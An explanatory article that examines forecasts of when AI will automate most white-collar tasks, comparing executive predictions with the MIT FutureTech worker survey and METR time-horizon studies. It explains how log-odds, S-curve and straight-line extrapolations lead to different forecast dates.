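# Forecasting when AI will complete most white-collar tasks: what S-curve and linear extrapolations can support

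## What the forecasts claim and the measures they use

A forecast of white-collar automation estimates when AI systems will do most of the work people now do at a computer, such as drafting contracts, keeping accounts, planning projects and writing software. Some forecasts come from company executives in interviews. Others come from research groups, which test AI models on a sample of tasks, record how often they succeed, fit a curve to the results across several years of model releases and extend the curve to a later year. Many of the dates fall between 2027 and 2030, but they are mostly for different events, so the forecasts agree less than they seem to.

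### Three forecasts

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* in a video interview that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance* gives the full wording. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

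Suleyman's prediction contains two claims. Human-level performance concerns the quality of the output, while full automation concerns who does the work. Full automation could mean either that a model can do the task alone or that firms have actually handed the task over, and Suleyman's reasons do not settle which he meant. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported that he pointed to the exponential growth of computing power. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he added that software engineers already use AI for the vast majority of the code they produce. Both are grounds for expecting progress, but neither measures how often a model gets a contract or a set of accounts right, and the journalists who covered the interview reported no such measurement.

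Suleyman has since loosened the forecast. *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* (Roth, 2026) reports that in June, on the podcast *Decoder*, he insisted he had said tasks, not jobs. His examples were sending an email, talking to a colleague and making a PowerPoint, and he described the result as work that goes faster. He had said tasks, but the shift from full automation to faster work was new. In December he told a conference that models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls this forecast "slightly roomier" than the February one. Because a forecast like this has no list of tasks and no stated standard, it is easy to adjust and will be hard to score.

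Other executives have made similarly broad forecasts, usually about jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could take up to half of entry-level white-collar roles and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Ford's Jim Farley expected AI to halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) again gave Amodei's window as five years in November 2026, which moved its end from 2030 to 2031. By contrast, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and that his "intuitions were just off" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*).

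MIT's FutureTech research group asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to thousands of text tasks. Its paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), projected that by 2030 the best models would succeed on most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time. An earlier version, which Axios covered in *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, projected 80% to 95% by 2029, so both years are cited.

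METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, works with a narrower set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In March 2025, its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) projected that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. The projection uses a 50% success rate. The paper's current version is titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the added word "Software" matters when quoting the result because the projection covers only software tasks.

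| | Suleyman, February 2026 | Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | Kwa and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Professional work at a computer | Text tasks, from most occupations, on which a language model could save time | Software and research-engineering tasks |
| Standard for success | "Human-level", not defined | A worker judges that a manager would accept the output | An automatic score reaches a threshold set to match human performance |
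| Predicted level | "Most" tasks | 88–97% of attempts, depending on task length | 50% of attempts at month-long tasks |
| Human help | None ("fully automated") | No edits, but the prompt holds all the information needed | None during the task, but the instructions are self-contained |
| Date | February to August 2027 | 2030 | Mid-2029 (central estimate) |
| Data | None offered | Over 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models | 170 tasks, 12 frontier models |

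Any one of these forecasts could come true while another fails. Suppose that in 2030 a model given all the facts drafts an acceptable legal memo nine times in ten. That would fit the MIT projection, but a law firm that cannot tell which memos are bad would still have a lawyer read them all, so the task would not be fully automated. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens similarly warns against reading a success rate as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. Or suppose that by 2029 coding agents finish half of all month-long programming projects, while the share of acceptable answers to ordinary office tasks has stalled at 75%. METR's projection would then have held, and MIT's would look unlikely to hold.

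### Tasks, success rates and time horizons

A task is one piece of work within an occupation, such as drafting a contract summary, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Economy-wide lists of tasks usually come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and what each involves, and the MIT group drew its sample from it. Researchers can count the tasks on such a list, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each one. An accountant may spend every morning on one task and do another once a quarter, and an unweighted count treats the two alike. Most tasks, most working hours and most of the wage bill are different thresholds, and Suleyman did not say which he meant.

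The success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard, called the quality threshold, and it means very little without that threshold. Across all the models in the MIT survey, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient without edits, 49.7% of the same answers were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Success rates are also ambiguous, since a rate of 50% might mean that a model has an even chance on every task or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Employers can delegate the tasks in the reliable third if they know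 which ones they are. Otherwise, they have to check everything.

Both research groups measure a task's difficulty by how long a competent person takes to complete it. The MIT group asked its survey workers for this time. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply the n times together and take the nth root, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating). These professionals start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on some real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense may therefore take much less time for somebody who already knows the project.

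METR computes its main measure, the time horizon, from models' success rates and human completion times. Researchers run a model on many tasks of different lengths, fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster. The time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, though the name misleads people into thinking it means how long the AI can work unattended.

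The estimates are also rough. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In METR (2026), a METR researcher reported having no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length they complete 50% of the time. If that ratio holds, a model with a 50% horizon of one month (167 working hours) would have an 80% horizon of only about 28 to 42 hours, roughly a working week.

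### Log-odds, S-curves and straight lines

Both groups fit their curves on a scale called log-odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure: 1 at a success rate of 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so for a success probability *p*,

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a series of models gains exactly 1 each year, starting from −3:

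| Year | Log-odds | Odds | Success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 95% | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 55 | 98% | 3 |

On a chart of log-odds against years this is a straight line. On a chart of success rates it is an S-curve, also called a logistic curve, which climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The algebra is short. If the log-odds in year *t* are *a* + *bt*, then solving for *p* gives

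*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)),

and that is the equation of the S-curve.

In the table, the models improve at the same pace throughout. The curve flattens at the top because few failures are left to remove, but the failure rate still falls by about 60% a year in the last two years. It is easy to mistake the flattening for a slowdown, or to make the opposite mistake and treat the steep middle of the curve as the normal rate of progress.

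The same conversion works for task length. The success-duration slope is the change in the log-odds of success when human completion time rises tenfold, and in the MIT data it is −0.27. At that slope, making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%, but a 95% success rate only to about 93.5%.

A "linear trend" can therefore mean several things, depending on which scale the line is straight on. Suppose a model family scores 50% one year and 73% the next. A straight line in percentage points gives 96% in the third year and 119% in the fourth, which is impossible. A straight line in log-odds gives 88% and then 95%. The two forecasts use the same data but differ by a year on when the models pass 95%. The log-odds line also assumes a ceiling of 100%. If some tasks depend on things a model will never have access to, the real ceiling is lower, but the early data may look much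 the same whether the ceiling is 100% or lower.

METR's trend over time is a straight line on a third scale, the logarithm of task length. This means the time horizon doubles at a regular interval, called the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the best model in early 2025 at around 50 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months. Reaching 167 hours requires a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. At that rate, this would take about four and a half years, until mid-2029. Unlike a success rate, a time horizon has no maximum that would force the line to flatten.

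### Questions to put to a forecast

1. Which tasks did the forecaster test, how did they choose them, and who decided what counted as success? Suleyman's forecast gives no answer here, and so there is little to examine under the next two questions.

2. What curve did they fit, and on which scale is it straight? The reader also needs to know how many years of data the curve rests on and how far past the data the forecast date lies.

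3. Would another reasonable curve through the same points give a different year? If it would, the forecaster's choice of curve is doing some of the forecasting.

4. Can the past pace continue? Mertens and colleagues describe their own projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power, better hardware and better algorithms may all slow down. Kwa and colleagues allow for a change in either direction, since AI that helps with AI research could speed the trend up.

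5. Does a trend in one kind of work carry over to another? According to METR, time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but on tasks where the model has to operate a computer by sight they are 40 to 100 times shorter.

6. What would success on tasks mean for jobs? Most jobs include some work outside any of these samples, and an employer has to find the model worth its cost, give it the information it needs and decide who answers for its mistakes.

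## How the MIT worker survey turned job tasks into success rates

The survey behind the MIT projection for 2030 opened in September 2025, and an early version of the paper used about 17,000 ratings. For the revised version of July 2026, Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. Several of the researchers' choices probably make the survey's 60% success rate higher than a firm would get by giving the same models its own work, though a few have the opposite effect.

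### Choosing the tasks

The researchers began with O*NET's 18,786 task descriptions. Because a language model cannot do physical work, they had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only model would save an average worker on each task without lowering quality. They kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) for which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%.

Ten percent of an hour is six minutes, so this is a low threshold. The instructions to GPT-4 place scientific experiments just above it, because a model can help document the protocol. Even so, the screen removes 7,018 tasks. Language models would presumably fail at most of them, so the success rate is higher than it would be for all work. The effect is probably smaller for office work, because less of it is physical.

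GPT-4's estimates are also only guesses about where a model would be useful, so the screened list is rough. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a national sample of US workers which tasks they use generative AI for. They found that exposure scores, which estimate how much AI could help with a task or occupation, explain some but far from all of the variation in use. Workers may ignore a tool that would help them, so low use does not show that GPT-4 was wrong.

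The list also includes text-based tasks done by waiters, drivers, builders and others outside white-collar work. About one in seven of the first 17,205 ratings concerned food service, personal care, transport, construction and similar jobs. Without those jobs, the success rate in that early data falls only slightly, from 60% to about 58%.

### Writing the examples

O*NET descriptions, such as "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts" (the full text of one), are too general to give to a model. So GPT-5 wrote six concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words at most and written for an experienced worker. GPT-5 then checked that each example represented a meaningful part of the task, could be answered by a model in text, and contained all the necessary information. It rewrote the ones that failed, up to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still lacked enough valid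 examples, which left 11,536. Just over half of those had ratings by July 2026.

In one example of the scheduling task, the worker is in charge of a 150-room hotel from Friday to Sunday, with 92% of the rooms expected to be full. There are 14 housekeepers, but two have called out for Saturday and one is a trainee who must work alongside someone else. Clean linen will not arrive until 10 on Saturday morning. There is a wedding that evening, a group of 40 checks out late on Sunday, and one of the guest elevators is broken. Staff may work at most 10 hours a shift, with 12 hours of rest between shifts, and no more than 760 hours in total over the weekend. The worker must produce a roster, notes on duties and a short rationale.

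This is a fair amount to juggle, and it looks like something a hotel manager might really face. But a manager would first have to find most of it out. Somebody has to notice that the linen is late and work out that this affects the Saturday shifts, and here GPT-5 has already done so and has also listed what the answer should contain. Supplying the context in this way almost certainly raises the success rate. The researchers accept the point. According to Murray, they note that in practice the information may be incomplete, hard to integrate or subject to regulation. Neil Thompson, who directs the group, calls the work of getting a model into actual use the "last mile" and told a conference in April 2026 that it "is a big deal", as reported by Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*

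A smaller effect works in the opposite direction. A manager who has run the hotel for years knows who works well together and which floors take longest to clean, and a 150-word prompt cannot include all of that. A model with access to the hotel's past rosters might do better than one that sees only the prompt.

The requirement that a model can answer in text also has mixed effects on the success rate. It excludes tasks such as editing files or navigating a company's software, which would probably have lowered the rate. METR's much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight suggest this. Some examples keep the office task but don't require the model to produce the file. One asks for a 10-to-12-slide status presentation, which a worker estimated would take a person four hours, but the model returns text from which somebody still has to build the slides. However, the models had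 to work without the spreadsheets and company records that an office worker would use, which probably made them fail some tasks they would otherwise have completed.

Repeated exchanges with people are missing too. After the hotel manager posts the roster, a housekeeper may say she cannot work Sunday, and the manager has to change it. Other examples replace a conversation with a plan for one. In a tutoring task, a student with dyslexia needs help with an essay on a poem, and the model has to outline how it would run the 30-minute session. A good outline is some evidence that the model can tutor, but a tutor also has to notice when the student has stopped following. I expect this substitution to raise the success rate, although the survey doesn't measure by how much.

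The researchers' main safeguard was to have each worker confirm, before rating anything, that they understood the example and that it was realistic and representative of the O*NET task. If not, the researchers withdrew the example and showed another. This should catch invented situations that no hotel would face. It helps less with the missing context, since a realistic example can still begin after the hard part of the job is over.

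### How the models answered

The researchers gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, using the same prompt and default settings for each. They chose the models for variety. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but 21 models have 100 billion parameters or fewer, and the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has about one billion. Sixteen were released in 2023 or 2024.

The pooled success rate depends on the mix of models in the survey, and this mix lowers it. For the best models alone, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Even the newest models in the survey were more than a year old by December 2026.

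The prompt limited answers to 700 words to reduce the raters' workload. This could have hurt the models on tasks that needed longer answers, and GPT-5 had written the examples so that a good response might run to three pages. Mertens and colleagues reply that 84% of the answers stayed under 600 words, so few came close to the limit. This only partly answers the concern, because the prompt also told the models to be concise and to write less than the maximum if possible. Some might have written 1,500 words if allowed.

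The limit may also have helped the models, especially on long tasks. Workers estimated how long each example would take a person, usually after reading the AI answers. Among the first 17,205 ratings, the median estimate was 2.5 hours, and one in ten was 30 hours or more. One example, estimated at a week, asks for a nine-month leadership program at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum, mentoring, a measurement plan and a $150,000 budget. A specialist who spends a week on this presumably talks to plant managers and the union and hands in more than 700 words, while the model only has to write a convincing outline. If workers reported the time for the full job but rated the outline, the measured success rates for long tasks are too high and fall too little as tasks get longer.

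### What a score of 7 means

Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9. A 1 means that somebody would have to start again from scratch, and a 7 means that the answer is minimally sufficient as it stands. The researchers treat 7 or more as a success, on the reasoning that a manager would accept the work without edits. The shares at the three thresholds (60%, 49.7% and 27%) also give the approximate share of answers at each of the top scores:

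| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Not usable without edits | 40% |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits | 10% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 23% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

Under the no-edits rule, an answer that needs a two-minute correction counts as a failure, even if it might save an office worker an hour. AI is therefore likely to save time on more than 60% of these examples.

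Surprisingly few answers scored exactly 7. Raters judged most of the passing answers to be at least as good as an average worker's, and the most common passing score was the highest one. These scores are generous for a set of models that includes several small and old ones. All five answers the raters saw came from models, so they had no human answer for comparison and relied on their own idea of "average". OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, by contrast, compares the model's work with a professional's. Seeing five answers together may also have affected the scores, because a passable answer looks better next to a poor one.

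For the hotel example, the paper prints one good and one bad answer. The good one names a person or team for every shift, gives the hours for each, and correctly totals them at 514. The bad one lists how many people work when, then states that the roster respects the budget and the rest rules. The worker found it confusing and noted that it missed steps. Its shifts add up to about 402 hours, under the limit of 760, so the claim about the budget was true, but the manager would have had to add up the hours to check. Marking the answer down for this is reasonable, because people need to be able to follow a roster. But it means that the score measures whether an answer looks ready to use, and correctness is only part of that.

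The same gap can also raise a model's score. In another example, a restaurant's payment system has failed and the model has to write three checks for a table of five. Two of the checks share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, which should come to $3 each. The bad answer charges $6 on both, so with tax each check is $3.24 too high. The rater noticed factual errors, which could be found using only the prompt. A wrong statement about tax law or a drug interaction is harder to spot, and a rater who misses it suffers no consequences. A real manager may discover the mistake a month later, and by then would probably have rejected some of the answers that scored 7 or above.

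### Who gave the ratings, and which ones counted

The raters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to live in the United States and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. They picked a task from a list for that occupation, which may have favored tasks they knew well. The researchers could directly verify the work history of some raters, and those raters gave much the same responses as the others.

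Six months of experience may not be enough to see what is wrong with a contract, though it is enough to know what a finished roster looks like. In the more demanding occupations, raters with longer experience would probably be stricter. People in these occupations are also harder to recruit. In the early data, the typical rated occupation paid $29 an hour, compared with $33 for the full set the researchers want to cover, and jobs requiring a postgraduate degree were slightly underrepresented. Mertens and colleagues think occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate, in which case the success rate is too high.

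Nobody told the raters that the answers came from AI. This is a sensible precaution for judging the work itself, since people who dislike or distrust AI might otherwise mark it down. But managers in a firm usually know when a draft came from AI and may check it more carefully than they would a colleague's, so the acceptance rate in practice could well be lower.

The researchers then excluded 43% of their data, up from about 35% in the early version. They removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, rushed through the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible completion times or rated nearly everything the same. They also removed anyone who felt unable to judge the answers from the information given.

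Some filtering was clearly necessary. A person who clicks at random on a nine-point scale gives a 7 or higher a third of the time, so if all the excluded data had been random clicks, the success rate without filtering would have been about 49% instead of 60%. Random clicks don't measure AI performance, so removing them would make the estimate more accurate. But the rule against uniform ratings could also exclude careful workers who thought all five answers were fine or all five were useless. Excluding people who lacked the context to judge also leaves the clearer examples, on which models probably do better. The overall direction of the bias is uncertain, and the bias could matter because so much data was removed.

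The order of the answers mattered less. Until early February 2026, the survey showed the models' answers in a fixed order, which might have raised or lowered the ratings of a model that always came first. The researchers then switched to a random order and compared the two sets of ratings. In the early data, their fitted curves give a success rate of about 60% under the fixed order and 61% under the random one for a task of median length. When they corrected all the early ratings for position effects, the figure was around 57%.

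### What the 60% refers to

The 60% is a share of ratings, each counted once, regardless of how many people do the task or how often. The ratings cover text answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models answered short, self-contained examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. By GPT-4's estimate, a language model would save a worker at least 10% of the time spent on each of these tasks. An answer succeeded if a US worker gave it a score of 7 or more. The workers whose ratings counted had at least six months in the occupation, found the example realistic, did not know that a model had written the answer, and passed the researchers' quality checks.

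## Fitting a curve and projecting it to a year

The survey's 60% success rate mixes models from 2023 with models from 2025, so it isn't enough to project a date. To do that, Mertens and colleagues fit a curve in which success depends on both a model's release date and how long the task takes a person. They use only frontier models, defined as the best performers available in each quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. This leaves 31,596 of the 60,845 ratings. A score of 7 or more still counts as a success.

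### The equation

The July 2026 fit by Mertens and colleagues is

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × *R* − 0.308 × log10(*T*),

where *R* is the model's release date in years since January 1, 2023, and *T* is the human completion time in minutes. Anyone who wants to reuse the equation should check the unit, because hours give quite different answers. With minutes, a model released in April 2024 has a predicted success rate of 67% on a 6-minute task, 57% on a task of 2¾ hours and 44% on one of 120 hours. These match the starting points of the paper's own projections. (The paper calls the longest of these tasks "5 days", which works only if a day has 24 hours. For an office worker it is three weeks.)

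The first number, 0.438, sets the height of the curve. It is the log-odds for a one-minute task and a model released at the start of 2023, which corresponds to a 61% success rate. The survey has almost no tasks that short and no models that old, so the number means little by itself.

The second number is the yearly gain in log-odds, 0.411, which means that a model released one year later has about 1.5 times the odds of success. The forecast date depends on this number more than on anything else in the equation. The yearly gain also depends somewhat on who did the rating. In a similar fit to all 41 models, it is 0.414 among raters who passed every attention check and 0.336 among those who failed one, as one would expect if careless ratings blur the difference between good and bad models.

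The third number is the success-duration slope, which is −0.308 for frontier models, slightly steeper than the −0.27 for all models. For a model released in August 2025, the equation gives success rates of 77% on a 9-minute task, 71% on a 90-minute task and 65% on a 15-hour task. Dividing 0.308 by the yearly gain of 0.411 gives 0.75 years, so nine months of progress make up for a tenfold increase in task length.

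The equation is almost useless for predicting whether a particular answer will pass. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero when the explanatory variables add nothing, is 0.017. Whether an answer passes depends mostly on factors the equation leaves out, perhaps the occupation, the example or the rater. The 30,000-plus ratings are still enough to estimate the average trend fairly precisely, but an employer could not use the equation to decide which tasks to give to AI.

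The projection also assumes that the slope relating success to task duration stays constant, so newer models gain as much in log-odds on a ten-minute task as on a two-week one. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the slope change with release date. It flattened by 0.027 a year with a standard error of 0.031, which is not good evidence of a change. Letting the slope vary also barely affects the projected success rates for 2030. The rate stays at about 94% for a 90-minute task and rises from 89% to 91% for a 120-hour task.

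The assumption could still fail if the source of progress changes. When the researchers compared newer models with older ones, the curve moved up almost evenly, with slopes of −0.27 and −0.28. But models above 100 billion parameters had a steeper slope than smaller ones (−0.32 against −0.23), because their advantage was greatest on short tasks. If most future gains come from making models bigger, performance on long tasks may improve more slowly than the equation implies.

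### A 90-minute task, from 2024 to 2030

For a 90-minute task, log10(*T*) is 1.954, so the time term is −0.602 and the equation reduces to

log-odds = −0.164 + 0.411 × *R*.

Putting in a release date and converting the result to a probability gives:

| Release date | *R* | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2024 | 1.37 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Mid-August 2025 | 2.62 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Early December 2026 | 3.93 | 1.45 | 81% |
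| January 2030 | 7.00 | 2.71 | 94% |

The first two rows fall within the data and match the paper's summary that success on such tasks rose from roughly 60% to above 70%. The other two are projections. The last is almost four and a half years beyond the newest models in the survey, while the first two are only 15 months apart.

For January 2030, the same equation gives 96% on a 6-minute task and 89% on a 120-hour task. The published range of 88% to 97% is slightly wider at both ends. It is the spread between long and short tasks if the trend continues exactly, not a margin of error. "By 2030" seems to mean the start of the year, since the equation gives 93% on the 120-hour task by December 2030.

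Mertens and colleagues apply the same method to the two stricter standards. They project that by 2030 frontier models will match or beat an average worker on 85% to 96% of attempts and produce superior work on 78% to 91%. The first range is only one to three points below the range for minimally sufficient work, so if the trend holds, most usable answers would also be at least as good as an average worker's.

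The projection for superior work is harder to believe. Only 27% of all answers in the survey earned the top score. Frontier models did better than that, but the curve still has a long way to rise. The standard may also rise, because if average workers use these same models by 2030, a given answer will impress raters less than it did in 2025.

### The prediction for December 2026

The 81% figure is useful because researchers can check it now. If the trend has held, workers should accept about 81% of the answers that current frontier models give to 90-minute tasks. If models had stopped improving after August 2025, the acceptance rate would still be around 71%. A result near 90% would mean progress had sped up, and Mertens and colleagues would have trouble calling their projection an upper bound.

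As of early December 2026, no published results from the survey test this. *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson, 2026) reported in November that the most capable models produced usable work about two-thirds of the time, but that figure comes from the same 60,000 ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) uses 45,796 ratings of 47 model variants, extracted from the survey in August 2026. Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers in the paper's test sample, which is again an average over old and new models.

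Lyu and Thompson's results suggest that having a language model grade the new answers, though faster than asking workers, would not work. They tried 33 ways of using language models as judges on answers that workers had already rated. Most of the judges were somewhat useful for telling which of two answers workers preferred. But the share of answers rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% with Llama 3.3 70B, on the same set of answers. Calibrating a judge against workers' ratings could correct its average, but guessing the workers' average every time did about as well. A forecaster who wants to know whether the true figure is 81% or 75% will have to pay for more human ratings, collected with the same prompt and word limit as before.

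Evidence from other tests suggests that AI progress was fast in 2026. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents as coworkers inside an organization, ran models released at different points in the year on the same tasks. The earliest, GPT-5.5, passed 20.3% of them on a single run, and the latest, Astra 6.2, passed 68.2%. That is a gain of 2.1 in log-odds in less than a year, which would have taken about five years at the MIT rate.

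This doesn't show that the MIT trend is wrong, because the tasks and scoring are different. Passing an agent benchmark may depend on a few skills that a developer can improve quickly, while workers' opinions of a memo or a lesson plan may change slowly. Still, models that improved this much as agents have probably also improved faster than usual on written answers. If a new wave of the survey misses 81%, a result above that figure seems more likely than one below it.

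### Extending the same data as a straight line

Many readers will extend a straight line through the two observed figures, 60% and 71%. The gain was 11.5 percentage points in 15 months, or about 9 a year. At that rate, the line reaches 83% in December 2026, only two points above the S-curve, and 100% in September 2028, when the S-curve reaches 90%.

| Success rate on a 90-minute task | Straight line | S-curve |
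|---|---|---|
| 80% | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| 90% | August 2027 | September 2028 |
| 95% | March 2028 | July 2030 |
| 99% | August 2028 | July 2034 |
| 100% | September 2028 | Never |

The two forecasts differ by less than three months at 80% and by almost six years at 99%. The choice between them therefore matters much more for predicting when a firm can stop checking the work than for predicting when models will usually succeed.

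On the S-curve, the yearly gain in the success rate *p* is 0.411 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This is 10.3 percentage points at a success rate of 50% and 8.6 points at 30% or 70%, so a straight line is a fair approximation for a year or two anywhere in that range. The gain falls to 3.7 points a year at 90% and 0.4 points at 99%, so the straight line is no longer a fair approximation there.

The last few percentage points of success take longest because few failures are left to remove. Each year's gain of 0.411 in log-odds cuts the odds of failure by about a third. That removes about three failures per hundred answers when nine fail, but only one when three fail. Going from 90% to 95% takes 1.8 years, and going from 95% to 99% takes another four. For average-worker quality, Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success only by about 2035, and they stress that a projection this long is much less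 certain.

The straight line must be wrong eventually, but that doesn't make the S-curve right. For most of the tasks and dates in the data, the fitted success rates lie between 44% and 78%, where the two shapes look much alike. The S-curve's slowdown near the ceiling comes from its equation, including the assumption that the ceiling is 100%, and nobody has yet observed that slowdown in the survey.

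### The "first fatal error" argument

To justify this equation, Mertens and colleagues start from the assumption that a task contains critical steps, each depending on the ones before it, and that a fatal mistake in any step ruins the result.

1. Longer tasks have more critical steps. The number of steps is proportional to *T*^γ, so γ = 1 would mean that a task ten times as long has ten times as many.

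2. On each attempt, a model gets through some number of steps before its first fatal mistake. It succeeds if this number is at least as large as the number the task requires.

3. The number of steps a model can get through varies from attempt to attempt. Its logarithm follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal, with spread σ.

4. Newer models typically get further. The center of the distribution (again on the log scale) rises by a constant amount ρ each year.

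Under these assumptions, the log-odds of success are linear in both release date and log10(*T*), as in the fitted equation. The yearly gain is ρ/σ and the success-duration slope is −γ/σ. The slope is therefore steeper when longer tasks add more critical steps, and shallower when the model's performance varies more between attempts.

This derivation makes the equation reasonable but is not independent evidence for it. The result is a logistic curve because step 3 assumes a logistic distribution. Assuming a constant risk of a fatal error at every step of a task would have produced a somewhat different curve. The paper says its empirical results don't depend on this interpretation.

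The fitted slope is also hard to reconcile with the most natural version of this explanation, in which critical steps grow in proportion to task length (γ = 1). In that version, a slope of −0.308 would require a model to get more than ten million times as far on the best quarter of attempts as on the worst quarter. The much steeper slope of −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's software tasks would require a ratio of about a hundred, which is more plausible.

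The slope is more likely shallow because longer tasks in the survey add few critical steps for the model. An answer of at most 700 words can include only a limited number of decisions that could ruin it. If so, the slope reflects the format of the answers more than how models handle long projects.

### Why the doubling time is so short

The equation also gives a doubling time, as METR's trend does. To find it, ask how much later a model must come out to have the same chance of success on a task twice as long. Doubling the length lowers the log-odds by 0.308 × log10(2), and log10(2) is 0.301. Each year of progress adds 0.411. The time needed is therefore

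0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411 = 0.226 years,

or 2.7 months. METR's doubling time was about seven months, so office tasks seem to be falling to AI more than twice as fast as software tasks. This is misleading.

With a doubling time of 2.7 months, the task length at which frontier models succeed 60% of the time grew about 46-fold over the 15 months of data, from roughly an hour and a half to 67 hours. Over the same period, the success rate on a 90-minute task rose from 60% to 71%. Both statements follow from the same equation, but most people would find the first much more alarming.

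The difference comes from the shallow slope. When success hardly depends on task length, the curve is nearly flat, so raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 60% far to the right. In a more extreme case, the slope might be −0.01 and models might gain only 0.04 in log-odds a year. The success rate on a task that models complete 50% of the time would then rise by one percentage point a year, too little for an employer to notice, yet the doubling time would be 27 days.

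The results become absurd at longer range. For December 2026, the equation gives a 50% time horizon of about 77,000 hours, or 39 years of full-time work. Hardly any task in the survey takes a person more than 120 hours, so no ratings support that estimate. The equation also makes the time horizon very sensitive to the chosen success rate. In METR's data, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With the MIT slope, it is about 30,000 times shorter. For August 2025, that slope gives a 50% horizon of around 1,400 hours and an 80% horizon of under three minutes.

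Comparing doubling times between studies can even rank their rates of progress in the wrong order. With METR's slope of −1.08, the MIT rate of progress would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. A seven-month doubling time at that slope requires log-odds to rise by about 0.56 a year, compared with 0.411 in the MIT survey. This calculation is rough because METR fits a separate slope for each model, but it suggests that success on tasks of a fixed length was rising faster in METR's tests, even though the MIT doubling time is much shorter.

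Comparisons between occupations have the same problem. For text tasks done by healthcare practitioners, the survey's slope is −0.06, and if models improved on these tasks at the overall rate, the doubling time would be 16 days. For legal tasks the slope is slightly positive, so no doubling time exists. Neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they don't support the conclusion that AI is taking over nursing paperwork many times faster than accounting.

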